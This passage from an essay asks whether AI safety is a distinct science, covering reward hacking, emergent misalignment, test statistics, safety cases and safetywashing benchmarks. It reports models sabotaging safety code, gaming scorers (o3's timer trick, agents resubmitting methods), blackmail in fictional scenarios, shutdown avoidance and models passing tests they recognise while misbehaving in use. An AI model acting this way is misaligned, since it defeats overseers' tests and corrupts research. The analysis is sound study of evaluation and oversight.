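Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected the effect with reward hacking. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments from the company's production training. When it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and in one of them it tried to sabotage safety research code about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. As in the result with the security class, similar behaviour generalised differently once the context made it legitimate.

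On Woodward's account, this is a causal regularity rather than a mere correlation, because researchers can make the misalignment disappear by changing the stated purpose of the code while leaving the code itself alone. The regularity also holds across different models, datasets and training methods. But the rates range from a few per cent to about half, and researchers have no formula for calculating in advance what a new dataset will do to a new model.

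The proposed explanations mostly belong to machine learning. The training data fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be malicious", so this is another case of underspecification. The internal features suggest that the general solution may be easier for a network to reach, which is consistent with Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument about simple solutions. That argument existed in outline before the discovery, but nobody used it to predict the effect.

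### How close the candidates come

| Candidate | Scope | Survives | Numbers in advance | Home field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackability theorem | Any agent in a finite environment | Any change of training method | None on how often or how badly | Reinforcement learning theory |
| Power-seeking theorem | Optimal agents, with extensions to others | Most rearrangements of the reward | None for real systems | AI safety, with tools from decision theory |
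| Rice's theorem and related limits | All checkers, or all efficient ones | Any advance in AI | None about a particular system | Theory of computation |
| Goodhart's law | People, institutions and machines | Unclear without naming the mechanism | None | Economics |
| Over-optimisation formula | Language models scored by a learned proxy | Changes in proxy size and in the amount of selection | Yes, once α and β are known | Machine learning and statistics |
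| Emergent misalignment | Several families of language models | Changes of model, dataset and training method | A direction but no rate | Machine learning |

The theorems come closest to laws on the strict account, but they don't measure how often the outcomes they allow will occur. On Woodward's account, the over-optimisation formula is clearly ahead, because it has predicted results outside the range its discoverers had seen. It still needs tests with human judges and with models capable of manipulating their own scores, and researchers have to measure α and β again for each new setting. Emergent misalignment is further behind because it has no equation, though it has been reproduced under more varied conditions than most people would have guessed from the first experiment.

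The candidate laws that cover the most systems generally give no numerical predictions, and the one that predicts numbers well covers only a few kinds of system. This is fairly common in young sciences. As the last column of the table shows, theorists have also begun to derive that formula from the statistics of picking the best of many options. This makes it the easiest candidate for machine learning to absorb, which is a bigger problem for the view that safety theory is independent.

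Power-seeking is the exception, because its central question came from safety research. To establish a law about power-seeking in real systems, researchers would need something like the over-optimisation curve. They would have to measure, across agents of different designs, how the tendency to avoid shutdown changes with the number of options that shutdown would remove. The theorem gives a reason to expect such a relationship, but not its size.

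## Whether safety research has methods and standards of evidence of its own

Machine learning researchers already know how to run the kind of experiment that would measure how shutdown avoidance varies across agents. Showing that a particular system is safe enough to release may take a different kind of evidence. If so, safety research could have its own standards of evidence even if all its laws came from other fields.

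Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs its own methods and standards of evidence. Mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do and usually report its average performance. In Navaie's view, alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make a system do and set a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be. A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but a researcher who claims a system is safe has to account for the other 0.1%.

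### Absence and the worst case

Navaie treats these two requirements as independent, and examples that meet only one are easy to find. A proof that a sorting program always finishes within a certain time bounds the worst case, but it concerns a useful ability rather than an unwanted behaviour. A count of how many ordinary users receive a rude reply concerns an unwanted behaviour, but it measures how the system behaves on average, not in the worst case.

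The requirements are the same for the strongest safety claims. Let h(x) be 1 if input x makes a model misbehave and 0 if it doesn't. The claim that the model never misbehaves means that the maximum of h(x) over all inputs is 0, which is a claim about the worst case. The requirements differ if some rate of failure is acceptable, or if some failures do much more harm than others.

Adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make a model fail, has worked with both requirements for years. A standard way to train a robust image classifier is to solve

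min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change that an attacker might make, and Δ the set of changes allowed. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average of these worst cases. For some networks, researchers can also prove that no change in Δ will alter the answer, which shows that one kind of error is absent. Navaie cites work of this kind and counts robustness among alignment's sub-areas. His two requirements therefore separate safety research from the mainstream of machine learning, but not from the whole field.

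He could reply that adversarial researchers work on an easier problem. Alur and colleagues report that attacks on vision systems are often limited to small, mathematically bounded changes, while real disturbances include rain, fog and alterations to the scene. They also want safety guarantees to cover threats nobody anticipated in training. This would be much harder, but it extends the same problem. The workshop participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case could make systems too cautious and therefore less safe, as a car might be if it braked hard for every shadow.

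### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each test, independently of the other tests. The probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below 0.3%.

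A run of 3,000 tests without a failure is enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1%, far fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality needs for the same margin. But a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion such tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Aviation regulators use a design target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie mentions this figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable failure statistics or settled list of ways to fail.

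The rule came from outside AI safety. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes such tests as well established and typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI benchmarks and asks how much a result with no failures should change someone's mind.

Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and the two rates are equally likely at the outset. If it answers all 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark without harmful output, the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. Even a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no harmful answers only reduces the probability of the higher rate to about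 44%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer tests. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate is 0.1% or half that. The team would have to know both of its success rates, because its failure would provide no evidence if it broke unsafe and acceptable models equally often. A published attack success rate usually gives only one of them.

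The rule of three also requires independent tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a rule that an agent never broke in 456 runs. Those runs covered only 114 different tasks, and runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Counting every run gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate, while counting tasks gives 2.6%. A clean record also shows only that agents followed the rule as worded. Agents always obeyed another rule, to check usage before refuelling, but in one run the agent checked and then refuelled even though the reading indicated that it shouldn't.

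Developers' reports can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of one task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither count can be used directly in the formula, and readers cannot interpret a reported 0% without knowing the number of tests. The paper deliberately looked for zero or near-zero results, so it does not show how common this kind of reporting is.

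Even a valid bound on single attempts may not show how dangerous an agent is over many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that failed all ten tests at each stage. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, their analytic bound supports this claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support it for only 10.

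### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model is at least as likely to misbehave in a test as in real use. Suppose it misbehaves with probability q in real use, but recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)q, and n clean tests show only that

q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 99% of tests as tests, 1,000 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of 30% in real use. If it recognises all of them, it could pass any number of tests and still misbehave every time in real use. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot correct for it.

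Running more tests may not help much. Kaur points out that a model might adopt a single policy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. All the results would then depend on that policy, so together they could reveal no more about the model's safety than the policy does.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how multiplying the success rates of separate stages can underestimate an agent's chance of completing a task. Suppose every attempt at either stage of a two-stage task succeeds if some hidden condition holds, and fails otherwise. If the condition holds in 1% of campaigns, separate tests of each stage will show a success rate of 1%. Someone who assumed independence would expect an agent to pass both stages on its first two attempts once in 10,000 campaigns, but it would do so once in 100. They use the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that success rates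 in deployment are no higher than those in testing, whatever has happened before, and they state that their audit does not test it.

Deceptive alignment would violate this assumption, and so would good behaviour that depends on a formatting quirk of the tests. Navaie goes further and says that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment. This is true in a limited sense. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being openly flawed, a 45% chance of being well behaved and a 5% chance of concealing its flaws. An openly flawed model passes a test 10% of the time, and the other two kinds always pass. A pass then raises the probability of concealment from 5% to 9% and the probability of good behaviour from 45% to 82%. Good behaviour is still nine times as likely as concealment, because both kinds of model always pass.

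Navaie says that high-reliability engineering largely does not face systems that hide their faults, but there has been at least one similar case. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for it in the code. A trained model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to, and researchers have no reliable way to find that behaviour in the model's parameters.

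### How a safety case is built

Engineers in dangerous industries can't establish every safety claim by testing, so they combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear industry was an early user, and Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

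*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies the method to a machine learning component that recognises stop signs. With invented numbers, the central part of such a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the component misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- **Evidence:** it recognised every sign in a test set of 3,000 images.
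- **Argument:** the rule of three turns that result into the claimed bound.
- **Assumptions:** the images are representative of stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the car drives only there.

Writing the assumptions down lets a reviewer challenge them separately. If the car crosses into a country with different signs, the test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim.

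A good argument can also establish much lower failure rates than tests of the whole system could. If two brakes each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can check each brake's rate by running it for about 300,000 hours without a failure. A developer might similarly use one AI model to monitor another. But models trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes, and a monitor adds no safety if it misses every error the first model makes.

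Navaie cites several recent attempts to adapt safety cases to AI. The structure of a safety case comes from older industries, and it does not make weak evidence stronger. For AI, much of the difficulty is in supporting assumptions, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

### What researchers do in practice

Published research often falls well short of these standards. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of academic literature and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 results and kept 383 papers. The largest group developed and tested algorithms, such as classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data. The second largest presented simulations for training safer agents, and the third presented frameworks for analysing systems, including benchmarks and verification procedures. About 10% presented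 theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without an experiment. The tested algorithms frequently lacked the rigorous guarantees found in the theoretical papers.

The most common risk in the sample was noisy or unusual data, and the least common group included corrigibility and agents that tamper with their own rewards. This order partly reflects how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. Their search terms included variants of "robust", which machine learning researchers use for many ordinary problems with data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much alignment research appears, and that their search ended in November 2023. The review is therefore better evidence about the peer-reviewed literature of that time than about alignment research today.

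Navaie examined standards of evidence in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited independent verification of its main claim. The four with worst-case or adversarial results were the three papers on red-teaming or safety evaluation and the one on robustness. The other six were on learning from human feedback (four) and interpretability (two). Reporting worst-case results is supposed to distinguish safety research, but in this small sample only the papers about finding failures did it.

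Navaie's most striking result is that none of the ten papers cited independent verification, but a sample that small can't establish much. His 95% interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody could check how consistently he applied the criteria. He counted only replications, outside audits or red-team studies that a paper cited for its own central claim, which would miss any that appeared after publication, as replications usually do. Without a comparison group of mainstream machine learning papers, the pilot also cannot show that the two fields differ. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is in progress.

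He also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of a set of research standards. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his table gives averages between 0.75 and 1 for three of the four groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without outside replication or audit. The table therefore fits his view that outside checks are rare, but it does not show that researchers neglect verification altogether.

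### Methods from older fields

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see the methods in their sample as an extension of established safety engineering. They compare simulations for training agents to flight simulators, and they compare work on noisy data to reliability engineering. The similarities are real, but similar aims don't show where a method came from. Most algorithms in the largest group are machine learning algorithms, and their developers test them as other machine learning researchers do.

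The case for engineering is stronger where researchers need evidence about a finished system. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York guest post by Francis Rhys Ward, contrasts two groups working on "AI safety". Engineers who assure autonomous systems set safety requirements and then gather evidence that a system meets them. The other group, concerned with much more powerful future systems, began with difficult problems in decision theory and game theory. Ward thought each could learn from the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that engineering does not cover the whole field, but their objection does not rule out this kind of borrowing.

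Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, describes how machine learning developers might borrow methods from safety engineering. Engineers define the conditions in which a system will operate, divide them into scenarios, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard. They agree on an acceptable risk, design the system to meet it, and check that it does. His example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway is one death in 100 million hours. Machine learning developers, by contrast, tend to collect data from as many sources as they can. These data were often gathered for other purposes, and there is no guarantee that they cover the system's operating conditions well.

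His remedy is to collect training data deliberately for every scenario, then check what the network does between the examples. One proposal is to measure how far the network's output departs from a straight line between its outputs for two neighbouring examples. A small maximum gap means the output doesn't vary wildly between them, although he warns the available method may not scale.

He also wants AI methods for detecting near misses. Suppose a car stays two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumps out of the way. The car has met its safety rule, so a record of rule violations would not include the incident, but a safety engineer would want to know what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

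Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes a case for control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state. Perrier complains that much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, which makes results difficult to generalise or compare. In one toy model, w_t stands for a model's parameters at step t, u_t for a correction during training, and y_t for a measure of performance or safety, such as toxicity:

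w_(t+1) = w_t − u_t + ξ_t

y_t = c·w_t + v_t

The terms ξ_t and v_t are random noise. Given a suitable penalty function, which includes a term for letting the safety score stray from its target, standard formulas give the corrections with the lowest expected total penalty. But the second equation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the parameters with known weights, c. In a real language model, the relation between the score and the parameters is far more complicated, and nobody knows it.

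Perrier acknowledges that modern models may be too complex for such methods and that a precise objective invites reward hacking. He replies that control theorists have developed tools for uncertain systems, and that every optimisation method faces Goodhart's law. This reply is fair, but robust control usually deals with errors whose size can be bounded, and an objective can be wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

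### The missing specification

Engineering methods usually start from a statement of what the system should do. A stop-sign detector has such a statement, because each image either contains a stop sign or doesn't. Alur and colleagues describe similar examples in formal verification, such as proofs about neural networks designed to prevent collisions between drones and other aircraft. Engineers can write the required behaviour of these networks as conditions on numerical inputs and outputs.

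Nobody can yet write such a condition for "the assistant does not manipulate the user". Alur and colleagues note that properties involving meaning typically have no analytical form, so existing tools often cannot check them. They list suitable specification languages as a problem for future research. Dietterich concedes that even his more limited proposals lack an explicit specification of correctness, though he thinks engineers can detect bad behaviour without one. He also observes that general-purpose AI has defined operating conditions only in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology alter its scope and possible harms.

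A partial specification can still be useful. METR could have forbidden o3's kernel from reading the scorer's memory and used a program to enforce the rule. But that rule would not have stopped o3 from disabling the timer's synchronisation step, and a longer list of rules would cover only the tricks somebody had already thought of.

The lack of a specification is a serious objection to applying formal verification or control theory unchanged. It is a weaker argument that AI safety needs wholly new methods, because medicine already tests treatments without a complete specification of the human body. Kaur and Navaie both draw on clinical trials for this reason. How strongly a trial supports a claim depends on its size and design, and doctors continue to watch for rare side effects after approval.

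Patients can recognise that they are in a drug trial, and their expectations can change the results. Researchers therefore often use placebos and keep patients from knowing which treatment they have received. The equivalent for AI would be a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, along with evidence that it cannot. This may be the closest safety research comes to needing its own method, although the idea behind it is old.

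## Whether safety can be measured apart from capability

Even a test that no model could recognise as a test would have to distinguish safety from general ability, which are easy to confuse. A language model that makes fewer false claims about medicine is safer to consult, but it may make fewer only because it knows more. If most safety scores rose whenever models became more capable, machine learning researchers would be making AI safer without trying to, and safety research might have no separate subject.

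In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety can be measured apart from capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for passing off a gain in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this by training a larger model and advertising its higher score on a safety benchmark.

### A single score for capability

Ren and colleagues began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and recorded how 26 chat models scored on each. They rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and v is the list of weights, then

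capability score of model i = (Bv)_i

Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between chat models across all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 156 models, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation on 10 benchmarks. It therefore seems reasonable to speak of a language model's general capability.

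The next step was to rank the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, then compare the two orders using Spearman's correlation. If there are n models without ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treat anything below 40% as low.

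### Which safety tests follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The table shows a selection, with scores set so that higher always means safer.

| What the test covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
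| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get round safety training | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

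More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure capability, while tests of behaviour may not, but they caution against relying on this distinction without measurements to support it.

Calibration is a good example of why measurement matters. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always gives 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time is overconfident,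 but its Brier score is much better, at 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.049, because it is right far more often.

Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. Whether calibration looks like capability therefore depends on the formula used to measure it.

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They want researchers to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and advise them to concentrate on problems that larger models will still have. They also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for this research, because plausible verbal arguments on both sides had poorly predicted which benchmarks would turn out to be separable.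 They allow that speculation can help people notice possible failures, and give corrigibility as an example.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A company that can afford to train a very large language model can also afford more safety training, so more capable models could do better on safety tests even if safety and capability are distinct. Similarly, if the car manufacturers that spend most on engines also spent most on airbags, cars with higher top speeds could do better in crash tests, even though crash protection is not a kind of speed.

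*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that the correlation between capability and safety can depend on how researchers group the data. It tested 10 models in 10 languages and compared general knowledge with the success rate of attacks. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so attacks seemed to fail more often where models knew more. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03, meaning that a model that was unusually knowledgeable in one language was no harder to attack in that language.

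Spearman's correlation also uses only the order of the scores. If safety scores rose with each more capable model, from 90.1% for the weakest to 90.9% for the strongest, the correlation would be 100%, although capability would have made almost no practical difference. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also looking at the slope, because a benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when a gain in capability produces a large gain in the score.

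Ren and colleagues criticise alignment theory more strongly than these correlations justify. They list the distinction between misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation among the "dubious" arguments for alignment research, and conclude that many such distinctions make no difference. But their evidence on alignment came from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure whether people or AI judges prefer a model's answers. Neither would have detected the failure of the CoinRun agent, which skilfully ran past the coin. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if worrying edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using those benchmarks to measure safety, but it does little to discredit the concepts.

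Separability is also an odd way to define a field. If somebody invented a reliable defence against jailbreaks and every developer of advanced models adopted it, resistance to jailbreaks would rise with capability. By the proposed definition, research on jailbreak resistance would then stop being safety research because it had succeeded. Separability is sensible as advice about where to spend money next, and Ren and colleagues mostly use it that way. The companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, calls correlations "a good first step".

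Strongly negative correlations also make it hard to measure safety apart from capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, scored so that fewer correct answers count as safer. Its correlation of −87.5% with capability means that capability largely determines how models rank. WMDP can't be used for safetywashing, because more capable models tend to score worse, but it still measures a dangerous part of capability rather than something independent of it.

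### When capability predicts little

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on AI agents, including a test in which a model could blackmail somebody or leak information in a fictional scenario. They measured capability as the average of scores on two standardised tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. Among the first 21 models, released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.45. If that held generally, more knowledgeable models would tend to behave worse, which would be alarming.

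The correlation with capability became much weaker when Wang and colleagues added 19 models. It was +0.07 among the new models and −0.16 among all 40. The 95% intervals for the original correlation, the pooled correlation and the change between them all include zero. The data are therefore compatible with no relation or with a moderate one in the original direction. Capability did correlate clearly with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, at +0.60 among 20 of the original models.

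Models with similar capability could behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in only 19%. After an adjustment for capability, about half of the variation in this behaviour lay between developers, as did about two-thirds of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. (A correction for the number of groups lowers these shares to 34% and 57%.)

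The relation between capability and safety differed by developer. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to avoid blackmail and leaks more often (correlations of +0.71 and +0.59), while more capable Qwen and Mistral models tended to avoid them less often (−0.90 and −1.00). Each correlation is based on only four to eight models. Even if there were no relation, four models would fall in perfectly reversed order 1 time in 24, so the Mistral result means very little on its own.

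The differences between developers suggest that training choices matter more for this behaviour than general knowledge does. Wang and colleagues warn that they have not shown a cause, partly because their two knowledge tests leave out planning and tool use. They ran each model only once per test, and the scenarios were fictional. They also planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory.

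Some of the audit's findings concern the benchmarks themselves. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe and reports an F1 score, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 models in the comparison scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

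AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score and was one of the least capable. It may have refused more tasks or been worse at doing them. On R-Judge, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records.

### Low correlations and the meaning of safety

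A low correlation with capability is weak evidence that safety researchers have found a distinct property. How often a model answers in rhyme is probably also unrelated to its capability. Low correlations can also result from noise, although Wang and colleagues found that most of their tests gave consistent rankings when they split the questions in half. The blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed less well with each other, at 0.70 after a standard correction for test length.

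The score may also reflect a part of the product outside the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because the companies' filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The filters may be excellent protection, but a correlation between those scores and capability would not show how the models themselves respond to harmful prompts.

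Safety tests also agree poorly with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same capability label ranked models in similar orders, while tests with the same safety label did not. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that it took three separate factors to describe how 134 models scored on only eight safety benchmarks. One factor reflected how strictly a model refuses requests, and it was almost unrelated to another that included truthfulness.

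Safety tests can disagree because of their scoring rules. *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes models that refused 98–99% of harmful prompts but scored only about 42% on a content-moderation test, because refusals gave the test's classifier little to flag. A single safety score would average these results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so it does not treat such disagreement as a sign of bad test design. That seems likely, but it weakens the argument that safety is one measurable property with one theory.

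Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety benchmarks are normative, because they rest on judgements about harm, and sociotechnical, because harm depends on how people use a model, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argued. In their example, GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but people might judge it less safe because it could help design weapons and GPT-2 could not.

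The example also shows why low capability is a poor way to achieve safety. A disconnected lathe is very safe but useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that, for this reason, some researchers now count helpfulness as part of a safe answer instead of simply counting refusals.

Yu and colleagues show that circumstances matter in a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the versions of ChatGPT and Claude they tested each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that ChatGPT's potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use it. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage and does not count actual injuries. Still, testing the two models alone could not have revealed a difference of that kind.

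Their review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests that few designers think in these terms. In 79%, the main or only result was the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from milder ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues treat them as indicative.

The contrast with capability benchmarks is not quite as sharp as Yu and colleagues suggest, since those benchmarks also depend on people's judgements. Once the designers of a safety test have chosen what to count, how often a model does it is as much a matter of fact as its score on an algebra test. The normative choices do raise questions specific to safety research, but they don't necessarily make it a separate science. The remedies Yu and colleagues recommend come from risk management, probabilistic risk assessment and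 measurement theory.

### Training away ten known failures

All the correlations so far compare existing models. Those models differ in many ways at once, so the correlations can't establish whether changing a model's safety would change its capability. An experiment that alters one model and measures both is much better evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran many such experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, though mainly to find out whether AI agents could do alignment research.

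The experiment covered ten failures that benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

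The score was designed to reward broad improvement. On each of three to five benchmarks, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the new model had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The evaluators rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For each failure, they also hid one safety benchmark from the agents.

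The agents' top-ranked method improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. They tested the 30 ideas they received, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

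The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported involved cheating.

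These experiments are the best evidence here that safety can be separated from capability, at least for particular behaviours. They are interventions in Woodward's sense, and the agents reduced sycophancy or deception with little apparent loss of ability. But the check on ability covered only three kinds and would miss small losses. It also set no limit on capability gains, so a method that improved both safety and capability could pass.

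The methods were ordinary machine learning. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers to others. The agents took most of these methods from published research. The methods count as ordinary because they needed no principle specific to safety, only examples of good and bad behaviour and a way to adjust the model's parameters. The fact that a machine could do the work doesn't make it ordinary, since machines may one day do every kind of research.

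People decided that sycophancy was a failure, described it precisely enough to test, and collected several benchmarks that measured it in different ways. Some of the techniques the agents borrowed, such as altering the internal direction associated with refusal, also came from earlier safety work. The agents' success on these ten failures therefore supports the applied view for the stage after someone has defined a problem and found a way to measure it. It is much weaker evidence about how researchers find and define problems.

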